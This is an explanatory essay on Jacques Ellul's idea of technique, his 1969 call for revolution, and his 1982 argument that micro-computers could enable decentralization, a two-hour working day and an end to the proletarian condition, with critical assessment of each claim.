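# Jacques Ellul on Revolution, Micro-computing and Decentralization in "Changer de révolution" (1982)

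## What did Ellul mean by technique, and in what sense was he a determinist?

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French historian and sociologist best known for his account of technique, his term for the methods, mechanical or not, that people adopt in every field because they are the most efficient. He argued that technique had become the main force shaping modern societies, capitalist and communist alike, and that neither governments nor citizens controlled it. In 1969 he called for a revolution against the society that technique had produced, and in *Changer de révolution* (1982) he suggested that small computers had briefly made such a change possible. Whether these positions are consistent depends on what he meant by technique and how far he thought it determined the future.

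Ellul grew up in poverty in Bordeaux. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book drawn from radio interviews of 1979, he recalled earning his living from the age of fifteen. According to *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, he encountered Karl Marx's thought as a law student in 1930 and found in *Capital* an explanation of his father's long spells without work. Two years later he converted to Christianity and then joined the French Reformed Church, but he refused to give up either Marx or the Bible. After the Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, he raised sheep and grew potatoes outside Bordeaux and worked for the Resistance. His politics leaned towards anarchism. In 1944 he and other Resistance leaders hoped to rebuild the French economy on the federal and cooperative lines of Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the nineteenth-century anarchist. When the old parties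 came back instead, he concluded that political action could not change society. He returned to teaching as a professor in Bordeaux and wrote more than fifty books. He credited a friend, the geographer Bernard Charbonneau, with first showing him how much technology mattered.

### Technique and machines

Ellul's standard definition of technique is "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", which *Technique and Control* quotes from the 1964 English edition of *The Technological Society*. He added that this efficiency is relative to a given stage of development and that the methods belong to every field of human activity. The definition covers machines as well as advertising, propaganda, personnel management and economic planning. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) criticized the Marxist writer Benjamin Coriat for reducing technique to the machine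 and therefore describing the working conditions of 1930.

The English translation of *The Technological System*, which appeared in French in 1977, uses "technology" where Ellul wrote *technique*. Ellul called the same habit among French intellectuals a "grave error", because technology, properly speaking, is the study of technique. In quotations from the translation, "technology" therefore means technique in his wide sense.

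In Ellul's wide sense, an office procedure can be a technique. Willem Vanderburg, who interviewed Ellul for *Perspectives on Our Age*, explains in his preface that a technique comes about when someone studies an activity, builds a model of it, finds the conditions under which the model works best, and reorganizes the activity to match. Suppose a ministry pays its staff through a clerk who knows everyone and works out the wages in his own way. An efficiency expert times the work, divides it into steps, designs a standard form and requires it for every payment. The ministry now has a technique without having added a machine. Payments are quicker and contain fewer mistakes, but the clerk can no longer settle an odd case by relying on what he knows about the person involved.

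### Why he thought it escapes control

Ellul called this escape autonomy. An autonomous technique, he wrote, "ultimately depends only on itself, it maps its own route". He explained in a note that he was using a shortcut when he wrote that technology "wants" or "does not admit" something, and did not mean that it has a will. Technicians at every level make the judgments, but their training and surroundings have so formed them that their judgments express the system's requirements. His claim is therefore about how engineers, administrators and experts behave collectively, and it needs an explanation of why they keep moving in one direction.

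This is partly because each advance creates a need for others. More productive farms and factories are of little use without transport, distribution and administration. Ellul noted that India wasted part of its excellent 1968 harvest because it lacked the transport to move it. People who work fast in noisy cities need quiet and entertainment, and these become fields of research and industry. Where change leaves the old or the unskilled without a place, the state sets up a social service with its own professional methods. The remedy for the problems a technique causes is thus usually another technique. In the ministry's pay office, the standard form soon requires a filing system, an auditor and a training course.

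The more efficient method also tends to displace its rivals, whatever people's convictions. Ellul's best example is Peru, which in 1968 asked the Soviet Union for help in mining the copper deposits at Cuajone. The Soviet experts reported that only the United States had the technique to do it properly and advised Peru to give the Americans the work, even though Peru's government had just expropriated an American-linked oil company. The example shows efficiency overriding ideology in the choice of a contractor, but not that Peru had to mine the copper. Ellul accepts that a country in Peru's position could leave its riches in the ground, though he denies that it could extract them on its own terms.

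He says much the same of politicians. They depend on experts for their options, and he thinks the results are generally disastrous when they override the experts for purely political reasons. His example is political interference in France's atomic energy program. The argument is weak here because it counts a government that follows its technicians as confirmation, and also one that defies them and fails. A real test would require looking for political decisions that went against technical advice and turned out well.

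By 1977 Ellul also held that techniques formed a system, meaning that nobody could alter one without disturbing many others, and that each passed information to the rest. A new device therefore fits into a place that existing techniques have already prepared, as "one more brick in the entire edifice". So he had little patience with books on how to make better use of the car or television. In the pay office, the old clerk cannot come back once the bank, the tax authority and the pension fund have all built their own procedures around the form.

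Ellul did not consider this autonomy absolute. He compared it to the sovereignty of a state, which cannot do whatever it likes but is still in a very different position from a colony. A lack of money can stop a technique, and so can a government, though Ellul expected the government to suffer for it eventually. He also wrote that no technique can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context.

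Marxists thought this gave too much weight to technique and too little to ownership. Coriat argued that capital decides which techniques come into use and picks only those that extract more labor from workers or control them more tightly. Ellul answered that technique had the same structure and effects in the Soviet Union. Coriat replied that China was socialist and the Soviet Union was not, to which Ellul responded that China had not yet reached the technical stage at which a comparison would mean anything. Neither man had the example needed to settle the dispute, an advanced technical society whose ownership both would accept as socialist.

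Ambivalence is a separate claim, and it would hold even if people did control technique. Following the historian Krzysztof Pomian, Ellul argues that the good and bad effects of a technique come together and that good intentions cannot separate them. He therefore rejects the usual opinion that a technique is neutral and everything depends on its use. In his discussion of population, for example, medicine, hygiene and drainage stopped infant mortality and famine from limiting population, and so raised it in countries whose production hardly grew. The people who drained the marshes had no better way to use drainage. In his view, people find such choices hard because they compare product X with product Y, when they ought to see that "accepting X automatically entails Y". The claim allows that techniques may differ in their mixture of effects, so one can still prefer one technique to another.

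### The computer in the 1977 book

Ellul begins his pages on the computer by calling it an enigma. He first sets out the arguments that it would centralize power and that it would decentralize it, and says the problem seems insoluble. A central store of data gives an advantage to whoever runs it, since one group could debate an economic plan with millions of facts that nobody else had. But public access to the data banks would give citizens new means of discussing politics. Local bodies could hand over their routine work and make better-informed decisions, and congestion at the center might soon make such an arrangement necessary anyway.

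Ellul then turns from what one computer can do, which matters little to him, to the effect of many computers in communication. Before computers, techniques had grown up in separate sectors, which people tried to connect with committees and regulations. Computers connect them through a constant exchange of data. A city can run as a unit once linked data banks cover its census returns, building permits, water supply and telephone networks, and air traffic depends on continuous contact between each aircraft and a large number of control centers. Another of his examples is the payment of civil servants. Each ministry used to pay its own staff, and a single machine in a separate agency would now pay them all. "Computers are the correlation factor in the technological system", Ellul wrote, and he likened the network to a nervous system, while warning readers not to press the comparison with animals.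 The system was not yet complete in 1977, but computers made its completion possible.

Ellul argues that the computer "will not, by itself, bring any democratizing or decentralizing" and will strengthen the opposite tendencies. If a computer appeared "in a desert at point zero of a society", he says, it could help individuals, but it entered a world of centralizing states, where technicians already held power and techniques already fitted together in a definite way. Privacy laws would not help much, he argues, because the state that controlled the files would also control the law. He calls the hope of a decentralizing computer a utopia, which reassures people while the data-processing system becomes established.

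Ellul complicates this in a later passage on plans for regional government in France, where he grants that technique can decentralize, provided that the decentralized part becomes "more strongly integrated into the system itself". He considers rigid central control obsolete and thinks computers allow something more flexible. A regional office might run its own payroll, for instance, so long as it used the national codes and returned the national records. Moving an office out of Paris would then not be enough to make the people in it free, since their freedom would depend on whether they could depart from the common method.

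Ellul had large computers in mind. He agrees with Jean-Marc Font and Jean-Claude Quiniou that the computer is a bulldozer, which nobody would use to dig a garden, and he thought it ridiculous for a medium-sized business or a small research institute to rely on one. The micro-computers that gave him hope in 1982 were small, cheap machines for just such users, so the bulldozer comparison does not fit them. He comes closer to describing them near the start of the book, where he dismisses the idea that factories will shrink and scatter across the countryside and traces it partly to an "unwarranted assumption that everything would shrink because certain devices are now so tiny".

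### Two readings of his determinism

On a strong reading of Ellul, technique fixes the future whatever people do. The conclusion of the 1977 book supports this reading: "Man can choose, but in a system of options established by the technological process". People may also steer events, but only within what technique provides, and they "can never get out of it at any time". Ellul denies that this makes people robots. They make real choices, but about secondary matters, and they judge them by standards that are already technical. On this reading, any attempt to change course would come from people formed by technique and would end up improving the system.

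On a conditional reading, technique fixes the future unless people break with it. The same book's discussion of feedback, the process by which a system registers its own results and corrects itself, as a thermostat does, supports this reading. Ellul held that the technical system lacks feedback because it takes in data about its own operation but very little about the harm it does outside. Computers could record much of that harm, but they cannot by themselves connect the record to the decisions that caused it. Ellul writes that this connection "is possible only through human mediation", and he presents it as a task: "We must be able to integrate into the technological system the qualitative external data" that could change the process at its origin. Setting readers this task would make little sense if nothing they did could matter. Yet Ellul also says in this passage that whoever takes it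 on lives inside the system, and that outside pressure of this kind conflicts with the system's autonomy.

Vanderburg, who worked with Ellul for more than four years, took the conditional view. In his 2004 preface to *Perspectives on Our Age* he wrote that technique had acquired only "a measure of autonomy", and that Ellul would have preferred a decisive human intervention to prove him wrong. This is a friend's testimony from ten years after Ellul's death, and it is better evidence of what Ellul wished for than of what he thought likely. Ellul left the matter unfinished in the 1977 book. In a postscript he promised a further study of whether the system was beginning to acquire feedback after all, and he named "the relationship between man and the computer" as the place to look.

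## What revolution did Ellul call for in 1969?

In *Autopsy of Revolution*, published eight years before *The Technological System*, Ellul described what a break with the technological society would involve, meaning a society that organizes its institutions, habits and beliefs around technique. The English translation again uses "technology" where he means technique. The book came out in France a year after the student revolt and general strike of May 1968, and Monoskop's *Jacques Ellul* lists it as the first of a trilogy on revolution that ended in 1982. Much of it is historical. Ellul argues that the revolutions of the previous two centuries often destroyed one power only to create a greater one, the modern state. In the last chapter he asks whether any revolution is still worth making.

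### A moral demand

Ellul called for a "necessary revolution", by which he meant a "revolution that must be made". People have a duty to make it whether or not events favor it. Marxists had long thought revolution necessary in a different sense, that history would bring it about. Ellul adds that the command is hypothetical, so he has to show that conditions call for it. The phrase "necessary revolution" was the title of a 1933 book by Robert Aron and Arnaud Dandieu. Ellul took it up in *Presence in the Modern World* (1948), where he dismissed communist and fascist revolutions as surface changes.

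Ellul sets two conditions for revolution. People must sense that they cannot endure life as it is, even if they cannot explain why. The basic structures of society must also be blocked, unable to satisfy the needs people express or to open a way to satisfying them. As long as some adjustment could ease the tension, Ellul expects those in control to find it eventually. Most people would prefer that, because they are no more eager for revolution than for war.

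A structure can be blocked in this sense and still grow fast. Technique and the state constantly expand, but always in the same direction, and no humane purpose from outside changes their course. Ellul writes that the state has not become less powerful or less managerial anywhere. A country may exchange an American constitution for a Russian one and still have the same kind of state, while an economic or administrative reform usually adds more techniques. He thinks people believe they live in a time of upheaval because they see regimes, philosophies and airplanes change every few years and overlook the underlying structure, which stays the same.

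Ellul admits that there is much less evidence that people find life unendurable. Most are happy to go on consuming and to ask the state for more. He finds only a vague anxiety, which he traces to a loss of meaning and a dim awareness that economic growth and human development have diverged. His example of this divergence is Sardinia, as the geographer Maurice Le Lannou described it. Fifty years of industrial effort and intensive sheep farming increased production and displaced other farming, but the island had to provide for its own social needs, and Le Lannou judged the result to be real underdevelopment. Ellul concedes that there is "no urgent revolutionary imperative" today, and that only people used to severe self-discipline can feel one.

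He also gives a reason why this might not change. He says the methods that organize and persuade people once pressed on them from outside, like a shell, but over the previous twenty years had become a skeleton, which people no longer feel as a constraint. If so, his two conditions work against each other, because the more completely technique and the state escape outside influence, the more comfortable people may be inside them.

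### Why poverty and class struggle are not its object

Ellul calls racism and the unequal distribution of wealth intolerable, and says that people must struggle against hunger and war. But he denies that this struggle is revolutionary, because the structures involved are not blocked. By 1969, he argues, everyone agreed that the Third World needed help and that workers' problems were urgent. Once most opinion agrees on a change, it happens without a revolution, much as factory owners had to change working conditions to remain owners. Marx's categories fitted the society of 1850, but a class struggle fought now would change little except who the managers are. He also thinks that defeating American imperialism would not cure poverty in Latin America, just as the end of colonial rule had not cured it in Africa.

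This is the least convincing part of the chapter. People can agree that hunger is wrong without agreeing to pay for ending it, and Ellul himself lists political and capitalist self-interest among the obstacles, then predicts that they will give way rapidly. His better argument is that American capitalists, trade unions and Soviet planners had all tried to solve the human problem by producing more. A poor family has good reason to want more production, but a society that provides it has not turned away from technique and may well have become more dependent on it.

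### What kind of revolution it would be

In 1969, Ellul called for a revolution "against the predictable course of history". He thought decolonization and the spread of social provision were likely to continue anyway, so revolutionaries didn't need to spend their energy on them. He thought they should instead try to stop or divert centralization, bureaucracy and the consumer society, which seemed just as likely to continue.

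The revolution would also be negative. Ellul thought that people rebel against a condition they cannot bear, and that a movement that starts from a design for a better order ends in daydreams or mild reform. He compares the revolutionary to a physician, who works against disease but whose work nobody calls merely negative. The comparison is also a reply to the charge of conservatism, because a patient who recovers does not have exactly the same body as before.

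Ellul argues that the revolution must be total because the parts of a technological society depend on and reinforce one another. Reforming only the universities, or only the distribution of income, reinvigorates the whole system. He even concludes that the individual is the only true opposite of such a society, since struggles between groups can end up strengthening it.

Finally, Ellul thinks the revolution can happen only in the West, which for him includes the Soviet Union. He argues that revolutionaries have to attack the technological society where it is most advanced, and that the rest of the world is copying the Western model. If the West rejected that model, other countries might reconsider their choice. He also says that Asian and African peoples could not possibly understand the revolution's aims. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark in the chapter that the same loss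 of meaning seemed to be appearing in Africa and South America.

### The three targets

Ellul calls for a revolution against the state, technique, and the psychological pressures through which the two together mold individuals. He puts the state first because, he argues, techniques develop and combine without anyone intending a particular kind of society, whereas the state deliberately coordinates and uses them. Like Proudhon and the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, he rejects even the temporary revolutionary state that Marx proposed. But he disagrees with Marx's description of the state as a parasite, because by 1969 people owed their economic existence and most of their satisfactions to it and wished only to improve it.

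When Ellul attacks technique, he is criticizing organization more than bureaucracy. People who complain about bureaucracy object to its delays and rigidity. A more flexible organization would satisfy them, but it would also strengthen the system.

The psychological pressures include propaganda, advertising, the flood of news, the cult of teamwork and the idea that a person is nothing more than their social role. Because people have internalized these pressures, Ellul says the revolution must act against each member of society as well as on their behalf.

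Ellul specifies that the revolution is against the technological society and "not against technology", although DeMeulemeester (1997), in *Understanding Technique*, notes that some have called him the grandfather of the anti-technological movement. He says that the idea that technique is innately evil is absurd and that he never held it. He objects to its primacy, meaning a society in which the most efficient method determines what people do. Still, he does not share the usual hope of putting technique to better use. An older essay that appears in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023) describes his aim as "Not control but reduction of technique", and the sacrifices he says the revolution would require support that reading.

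### The four losses

Ellul says that anyone who wants this revolution must accept four losses:

- lower efficiency in every area, including productivity
- a lower standard of living
- fewer large public programs
- the erosion of mass culture

Ellul said that people unwilling to accept all four together were not ready for revolution. He doubted that the young radicals of his day would give up their cars, bathrooms, records and transistor radios. He also rejected blaming society for these possessions, because he thought manufacturers would probably not have made them if nobody had wanted them.

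Ellul had held this idea for decades. Ingrand (2022) points out that the personalist "Directives" he wrote with Charbonneau in 1935 end with a call for an "ascetic city" in which people could live. Unlike revolutionaries who promise abundance, Ellul admits that living standards would fall, but he does not say how a society would share the losses. Cuts in large public programs would fall hardest on people who depend on them, and he mentions earlier in the chapter that a minority in the United States was living on less than $1,000. A lower average standard of living need not make such people poorer if the rich gave up more, but that would require a decision about distribution, which Ellul had set aside as a matter for ordinary reform.

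### Why he offered no program

Ellul refuses to propose a plan for two reasons. First, he argues that technique has become the instrument of all action, so revolutionaries who act can only perfect some technique. Street-fighting, for instance, teaches conditioned reflexes, which he calls the basic principle of Hitler's army. Second, the change he has in mind is too deep for the usual means. A new constitution, a party, an economic reorganization or a class struggle might bring minor improvements, but none would change the place of technique in people's lives. He mentions a federalist community and self-direction hostile to planning as forms the revolution might take, but develops neither.

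Ellul offers no plan and begins instead with individual autonomy. He wants people to recover the sense that they are individuals, stop feeling guilty about refusing the group's demands, and take direct responsibility instead of appealing to a higher authority. He admits that this will sound like old-fashioned bourgeois individualism. He also says that it will produce nothing, which he considers a merit.

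Autonomy depends on awareness, a disciplined understanding of how the technological society works and of what resisting it would involve. Every member of the movement must reach this understanding personally, because a few leaders thinking for everyone else would reproduce the rule of experts. Ellul rejects the belief, common after May 1968, that festivals, sexual liberation or drugs could overthrow the system. Traditional societies lifted their strict rules on feast days and then restored them, and he thinks modern society absorbs its outbursts in the same way. He regards Nazism as the one great revolution of the irrational, and it resulted in a stronger state with better propaganda.

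Awareness in turn needs contemplation. Ellul borrows this idea from the Mexican poet Octavio Paz, who held that people discover things through contemplation that science and technique cannot reveal. Ellul argues that someone who can stop and consider what an activity means is no longer guided only by the system's demand for more activity. He insists that this advice is for his own time, not a permanent truth.

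### Personalists and situationists

Ellul knew of only two movements that had thought along these lines. He had belonged to one of them, personalism, a French movement of the 1930s that put the human person before both the state and the market. Roy (2014), in *Revolution, Work, Resistance*, traces its first complete statements to Ordre Nouveau, a group that the Russian émigré Alexandre Marc founded in Paris in 1930 and that refused to side with either right or left.

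Ellul took his most concrete proposal from Dandieu, a member of that group. Dandieu wanted to separate the part of life that people can rationalize from the part in which they create. People could organize mechanical work as systematically as they liked, so long as this did not intrude on creative work, and everyone would do some of both. Nobody would then spend a whole life on repetitive tasks, which is what Dandieu meant by abolishing the proletarian condition. In a factory town, the teacher and the doctor would take turns on the assembly line, and the people who now work there all year would have time and energy for work of their own. Ellul writes that these principles "are still valid".

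The proposal shows that Ellul could accept machines and even strict rationalization within limits. It is also hard to reconcile with his refusal of a program. Someone would have to count the hours, assign the turns and train the newcomers, and a country that did this for millions of people would need a large administration. Ordre Nouveau had thought of a civilian work service, which Roy compares with the volunteer work camps that Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy organized in Silesia. Volunteers in a small camp might share out the work among themselves, but Ellul does not explain how a whole society could do so without the kind of organization he wanted to reduce. Ellul blamed personalism's failure on a lack of commitment, a drift into cultural protest and an inability to start revolutionary action in daily life.

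The other movement was the Situationist International, a group of radical artists and writers whose leading theorist was Guy Debord. The situationists rejected Christianity, which had strongly influenced personalism, but Ellul thought they understood that a total society requires a total revolution. He took from Debord the idea of the spectacle, in which people relate to one another through images. He also adopted the situationists' distinction between life and survival, which was all that industry had secured. Their remedy was the "constructed situation", a moment of life that people deliberately arrange together instead of accepting the routine they are given.

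### How could such a revolution begin?

Ellul's case against a program could also rule out his own alternative. He writes that "action is now exclusively technique", yet he insists that awareness must lead to voluntary acts. If all action is literally technique, those acts are too, and they will strengthen what they oppose. He needs the narrower claim that people practice technique when they organize and choose their methods for effectiveness. This covers the party, the coup and the street battle, but leaves room for acts that people do not choose for their results. Ellul seems to have such acts in mind when he recommends "makeshift devices" whose value is "their very lack of efficiency".

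People are unlikely to dismantle a modern state by inefficient means, and Ellul accepts this. He calls the choice absurd because its chances of success are minimal, and he answers the objection that individual awareness is impossible with "it is that or nothing". This is a coherent position for someone deciding how to live, since a duty can hold even when success is unlikely. But it does not explain how separate acts of refusal would combine into the explosion that he says must break up the technological society, especially as he has ruled out leaders and parties. His students often told him that they knew all this and wanted to know what to do. That was a fair question, though he took it as a sign that their ideas about technique were thin.

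DeMeulemeester suggests that Ellul's revolution resembles a religious conversion. People can prepare for a change in how they see the world, but they cannot bring it about by deciding to. Once it happens, it leads to new kinds of action. On this view, Ellul gives no program because there is no procedure for being converted, and commentators such as Patrick Chastenet and Darrell Fasching are wrong to turn his revolution into a political project. Ellul's own history lends this reading some support. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, he recalled believing that only the strength of the Holy Spirit could help people out of the crisis of their civilization. Because such help would come from outside the technological system, it would explain how people formed by that system could turn against it.

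The 1969 chapter does not rest on faith, however, and Ellul gives the will a larger role in it than DeMeulemeester allows. He writes of a decision and a wager, and says that the revolution can result only from careful preparation and determined efforts. In a letter that DeMeulemeester quotes, Ellul likewise says that people who decide to act have few possibilities for intervention, but that some still exist. He does not name them, but in 1982 he would argue that small computers had provided one.

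## What did Ellul think small computers made possible in 1982?

In *Changer de révolution* (1982), Ellul described a practical way to begin the revolution he had called for in 1969. The title means roughly "switching revolutions", and the subtitle, *L'inéluctable prolétariat*, means "the inescapable proletariat". By the proletariat he meant the uprooted and dispossessed workers of industrial society. He discusses them first and turns to small computers only in about the last seventy of the book's 290 pages. Coccimiglio (2021), in *Verso un’ecologia del tecnologico*, calls it probably the most pessimistic of Ellul's books and finds the hope near its end unexpected. Ellul thought small computers might end the proletariat's condition, which twentieth-century revolutions had only spread.

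### Why industry produces a proletariat

For Marx, proletarians are people who own no means of production and have to sell their labor. He expected their numbers to grow under capitalism and the class to disappear once a revolution had abolished private ownership of the factories. Ellul accepted much of Marx's account of capitalism. As Coccimiglio summarizes it, he agreed that capital gathers in few hands, that exploited workers multiply and become appendages of their machines, and that the number of possible customers shrinks. But he thought Marx had failed to foresee that revolution would come in 1917 to Russia, which had almost no proletariat, and that the technical system would later dominate industrial society.

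Russia offers something close to an experimental test of whether private ownership creates the proletariat. If it does, a country that abolishes private ownership should not have one. The Soviet Union started with few industrial workers, abolished private ownership of industry, and ended up with a very large proletariat. Ellul concluded that industrialization creates a proletariat, whoever owns the factories. A peasant who leaves his village for a state steelworks loses his land, his neighbors and his control over the working day, just as he would in a private one.

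The same reasoning applies to countries that industrialized later. Editora Rocco's *Mudar de revolução*, the publisher's notice for the Brazilian translation, presents the Soviet revolution, the Chinese path and the development of poorer countries as leading to one immense world proletariat, and adds that many countries had hardly begun to industrialize. On Ellul's view, then, much of the proletariat had yet to form, and a communist government in those countries would not prevent its growth.

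The Soviet case is good evidence that a proletariat can exist without private capitalists, but weaker evidence that industry is the cause, because Soviet and Western factories also shared a hierarchy in which managers gave orders and workers carried them out. Ellul remarked in *Perspectives on Our Age* that technical experts in the Soviet Union were exercising power more and more directly. Someone who blames this hierarchy could keep the large factory and let the workers run it, but someone who blames industrial work itself would want different tools and shorter hours. Ellul's 1982 proposals include both kinds of change, so they do not depend on settling the question.

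According to Coccimiglio, Ellul saw two kinds of proletarian in the advanced countries: the unemployed and immigrant workers, and people who are well off but alienated. Ellul expected social control and entertainment to keep most people from noticing their alienation, so that almost the whole population would become proletarian without knowing it. This stretches the word a long way, since an unemployed immigrant needs an income, while a bored engineer has one but lacks any say over the purpose of the work. The claim is also hard to test because it concerns a condition that people do not notice.

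Ellul's argument about unemployment is easier to test. He held that in capitalist countries technique was replacing human labor in the creation of value, so the new unemployment came more from the shift to a different type of society, with new models of production, than from an economic crisis. If he was right, an economic recovery would not bring the old jobs back, and governments that waited for one would be left with more and more people whom industry did not need. The alternative was to share out the work that remained.

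### From large computers to small ones

The 1977 book had given little reason to expect help from computers. Ellul had promised to study them further, and in 1978 he began a book on their effects on society, technical malfunctions, and how computers might help overcome some of these malfunctions. In his October 1986 foreword to *The Technological Bluff*, he recalled that computing changed so fast that he was always two years behind, and he abandoned the project after two hundred pages. He also admitted that he had been wrong to forecast in 1977 that computers were already powerful and fast enough and would need no further advance.

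The same progress in electronics that made large computers faster also made small ones cheap. A workshop or a village council could hope to buy a micro-computer and run it without a computing department, so Ellul's old comparison with a bulldozer no longer applied.

Many people in France already expected computers to decentralize the country. In 1978 two senior officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, reported to the French president on the computerization of society. They called the combination of computing and telecommunications *télématique*. They expected the new computing to give the basic units of an organization more autonomy, lighten its structure and make it more efficient. They also expected economic growth to depend on it, and wanted the state to balance support for competitive industries against help for weaker ones and for consumers.

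Ellul shared Nora and Minc's prediction about what the machines could do, but he wanted decentralization for a different purpose. A company that follows Nora and Minc can let its branches make more decisions to help itself grow. Ellul had described that kind of decentralization in 1977 and thought it bound the branches more tightly to the system. He wanted small units that could set their own purposes, even if that meant less growth.

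Other writers of the time were hopeful about small devices without expecting a revolution. *Informational Artefact or Enslaved Communication*, an essay from 1983, dismissed the computer for general use as still only an expensive gadget but saw some hope of change in microprocessors and interactive cable networks. Ellul's claim was much bolder. Looking back in 1986, he said that the new techniques made possible the economic upheaval he wanted, which had previously been impossible to carry out.

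### How a small computer might help a workshop

Ellul accepted that some of the new techniques served decentralization and gave people more free time. An invented example shows how they could do both. Suppose twelve people run a furniture workshop. They need four hours to set up their cutting machine by hand, then five minutes to cut each chair leg. When they need only twelve legs, the setup adds twenty minutes to each, for a total of twenty-five. A factory that cuts 480 legs at a time spends five and a half minutes on each and can sell its chairs for much less.

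Now the workshop buys a small computer that stores the settings and controls the cutter, and the setup takes twelve minutes. Each of its twelve legs now takes six minutes, including setup. The factory can buy the same equipment, but its time per leg falls only to just over five minutes, because it was already spreading the setup over hundreds of legs. The factory still needs slightly less time per leg, but it has lost most of the advantage that came from its size.

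Large organizations also have the advantage of knowing what is going on elsewhere. When the workshop runs out of oak, a head office with everyone's stock records can say where to find some. But if each workshop and sawmill in the district keeps its own records on a small computer and can answer questions over a telephone line, the furniture makers can find the oak themselves. Nobody then has to hold all the records in one place, and nobody gains the power that Ellul attributed in 1977 to whoever runs a central store of data.

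The same equipment could make the workshop more dependent. Its supplier might sell a program that accepts only standard designs, or a bank might lend only to workshops that report their output daily in a fixed form. The workshop would then be small and local but still tied to the system, as Ellul had warned in 1977, and a smaller computer does not prevent this.

Working time raises a similar problem. The twelve people work eight hours each, or ninety-six hours a day together. Suppose automation lets them make the same furniture in twenty-four hours of work. An owner could keep three people on full time and dismiss the other nine, or all twelve could stay and work two hours a day. If the owner pays by the hour, the second arrangement leaves everyone with a quarter of their former income, and most would probably prefer to compete for the three full-time jobs. People can share the work only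 if their income no longer depends on the hours they work.

### The program

In 1969 Ellul had refused to offer a program, but in 1982 he proposed specific measures. Coccimiglio takes her list of them from *Changer de révolution* itself. According to a review in the magazine *Esprit*, Chastenet's *Introduction à Jacques Ellul* (2019) gives a longer list under Ellul's statement that anarchy is the only possible solution. The review does not connect that list to a particular book, so the measures found only there may come from Ellul's other works.

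| Subject | Coccimiglio, on the 1982 book | Chastenet, on Ellul's anarchism |
|---|---|---|
| State and army | Give up the centralized state and military means | Decentralize the state and abolish the army |
| Working time | Shorter hours | Two hours a day |
| Income | Abolish wage labor and distribute wealth fairly | |
| Third World | | Convert Western industry in ways that favor Third World production |
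| Consumption and energy | | Refuse growth, consume less and produce energy locally |
| Management | | Self-management in firms and public administration |

Ellul may have taken the figure of a two-hour day from *Travailler deux heures par jour* ("Working Two Hours a Day"), a book that a collective called Adret published in France in 1977.

To cut the working day from eight hours to two without producing less, a society would have to produce four times as much per hour. Automation might achieve that in a furniture workshop, but it would do much less for a nurse or a teacher. If people were content to consume half as much, output per hour would only have to double. Besides being a moral demand, refusing growth would therefore help make the two-hour day possible.

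Other parts of the program would make two hours harder to achieve. Goods for the Third World take time to produce, and small units may lose some of the efficiency of large ones even with good machines. Ellul had accepted lower efficiency in 1969, so this does not contradict him, but it makes two hours a very ambitious figure.

Helping the Third World poses a difficulty, because if industrialization produces a proletariat everywhere, rich countries that help poor ones build ordinary factories will enlarge that proletariat. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul warned that a technique upsets an environment unsuited to it, and he was thinking especially of industrialization in the Third World. To be consistent, the aid would have to support production that communities could run themselves, such as small workshops and local energy sources. The aim of helping the Third World also shows a change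 of emphasis since 1969, when Ellul thought ordinary reform would settle world poverty.

The largest change is in what people would gain from the revolution. In 1969 Ellul asked would-be revolutionaries to accept four losses and promised them very little in return. In 1982 he still asked them to consume less, but they would have most of the day free, have a say in running their workplace and no longer depend on a wage. An assembly-line worker has much better reasons to want this revolution than the one Ellul proposed in 1969.

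The program also makes Dandieu's proposal for sharing out mechanical work look more practical, since the proposal had seemed to need a large administration. A town could now keep its own list of jobs and volunteers on a small computer, where any resident could check it. A local list would not be enough for railways or steelworks, which serve many towns, because those towns would still have to agree on who staffed them. Proudhon's answer was federation, in which local bodies make agreements with one another and keep the right to run their own affairs. Computers could make such agreements easier to administer.

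### The conditions

Ellul thought small computers made this change possible but did not "bring it about automatically". In the 1986 foreword, he gave two conditions: a "revolutionary socialism of liberty" had to come to power, and the economy had to undergo an upheaval, for example in pay and in the distribution of goods.

By a socialism of liberty, Ellul meant a socialism opposed to the state. He wanted to return to the ideas of Proudhon and Bakunin and take seriously those of Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-born philosopher in Paris who wanted workers to manage production themselves and considered the Soviet Union a new form of class rule. Ellul said this had nothing to do with modern socialism or communism. After the French Socialists won the presidency on May 10, 1981, he wrote in *Le Monde* later that month that nothing important had happened in France that day (cited in Rognon, 2017,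 *Le post-humain*). A socialist government that kept the central state and pursued growth would not meet his first condition.

The workshop shows why he needed the second. Automation without a change in pay gives three people full-time jobs and leaves nine without work, which enlarges the first of his two proletariats. If pay changed but power did not, the state could replace wages with an allowance and still decide what people produced and how. People would be free from want but still have no control over their work, like the well-off proletarians he described.

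Ellul had good reason to say that the machines were not sufficient. His claim that there had been no way to make the change before them is more doubtful. Cooperatives and federations are much older than computers, and Ellul himself had hoped to build on them in 1944. By his own account, the return of the old parties defeated that hope, which suggests that politics was a bigger obstacle than the lack of small machines. The safer conclusion is that, because of micro-computers, a town that wanted to stay small and run its own affairs would have had to give up less productivity in 1982 than in 1944.

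Coccimiglio reports that Ellul also wanted people to stop treating technique as sacred and to adopt an ethic of non-power, which meant deciding not to do everything one is able to do. The furniture makers could earn more by using their computer to time every movement, run three shifts and drive the next town's workshop out of business, but an ethic of non-power would lead them to refuse. Coccimiglio observes that this would require something like a spiritual conversion. Nobody can organize such a change, so the program faced the same difficulty that DeMeulemeester finds in Ellul's revolution of 1969.

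It is also unclear how the revolution would deal with the state. In the book, as Coccimiglio quotes it, Ellul says that revolutionaries should take hold of the positive possibilities of modern techniques instead of taking power, and use them only to liberate people. Yet in 1986 he made the change depend on a form of socialism coming to power. He may have meant that a movement would win office to hand the state's functions over to towns and workshops. But that looks much like the temporary revolutionary state he had rejected in 1969, since a government would need a great deal of authority to dissolve the army and end wage labor.

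It is also hard to say who would have made this revolution. Ellul no longer expected it to come from the political action of the working class. According to Coccimiglio, he believed that earlier revolutions succeeded when a group with an indispensable function in society tried to reorganize society around its own values, and that no such group remained. Automation makes this worse, because workers whom industry no longer needs cannot stop production by going on strike. Workers had the most to gain from a two-hour day but were losing their main means of forcing anyone to grant it, and Ellul thought they had a few years at most to act.

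## Did the 1982 argument contradict his account of technique, and why did he give up the hope?

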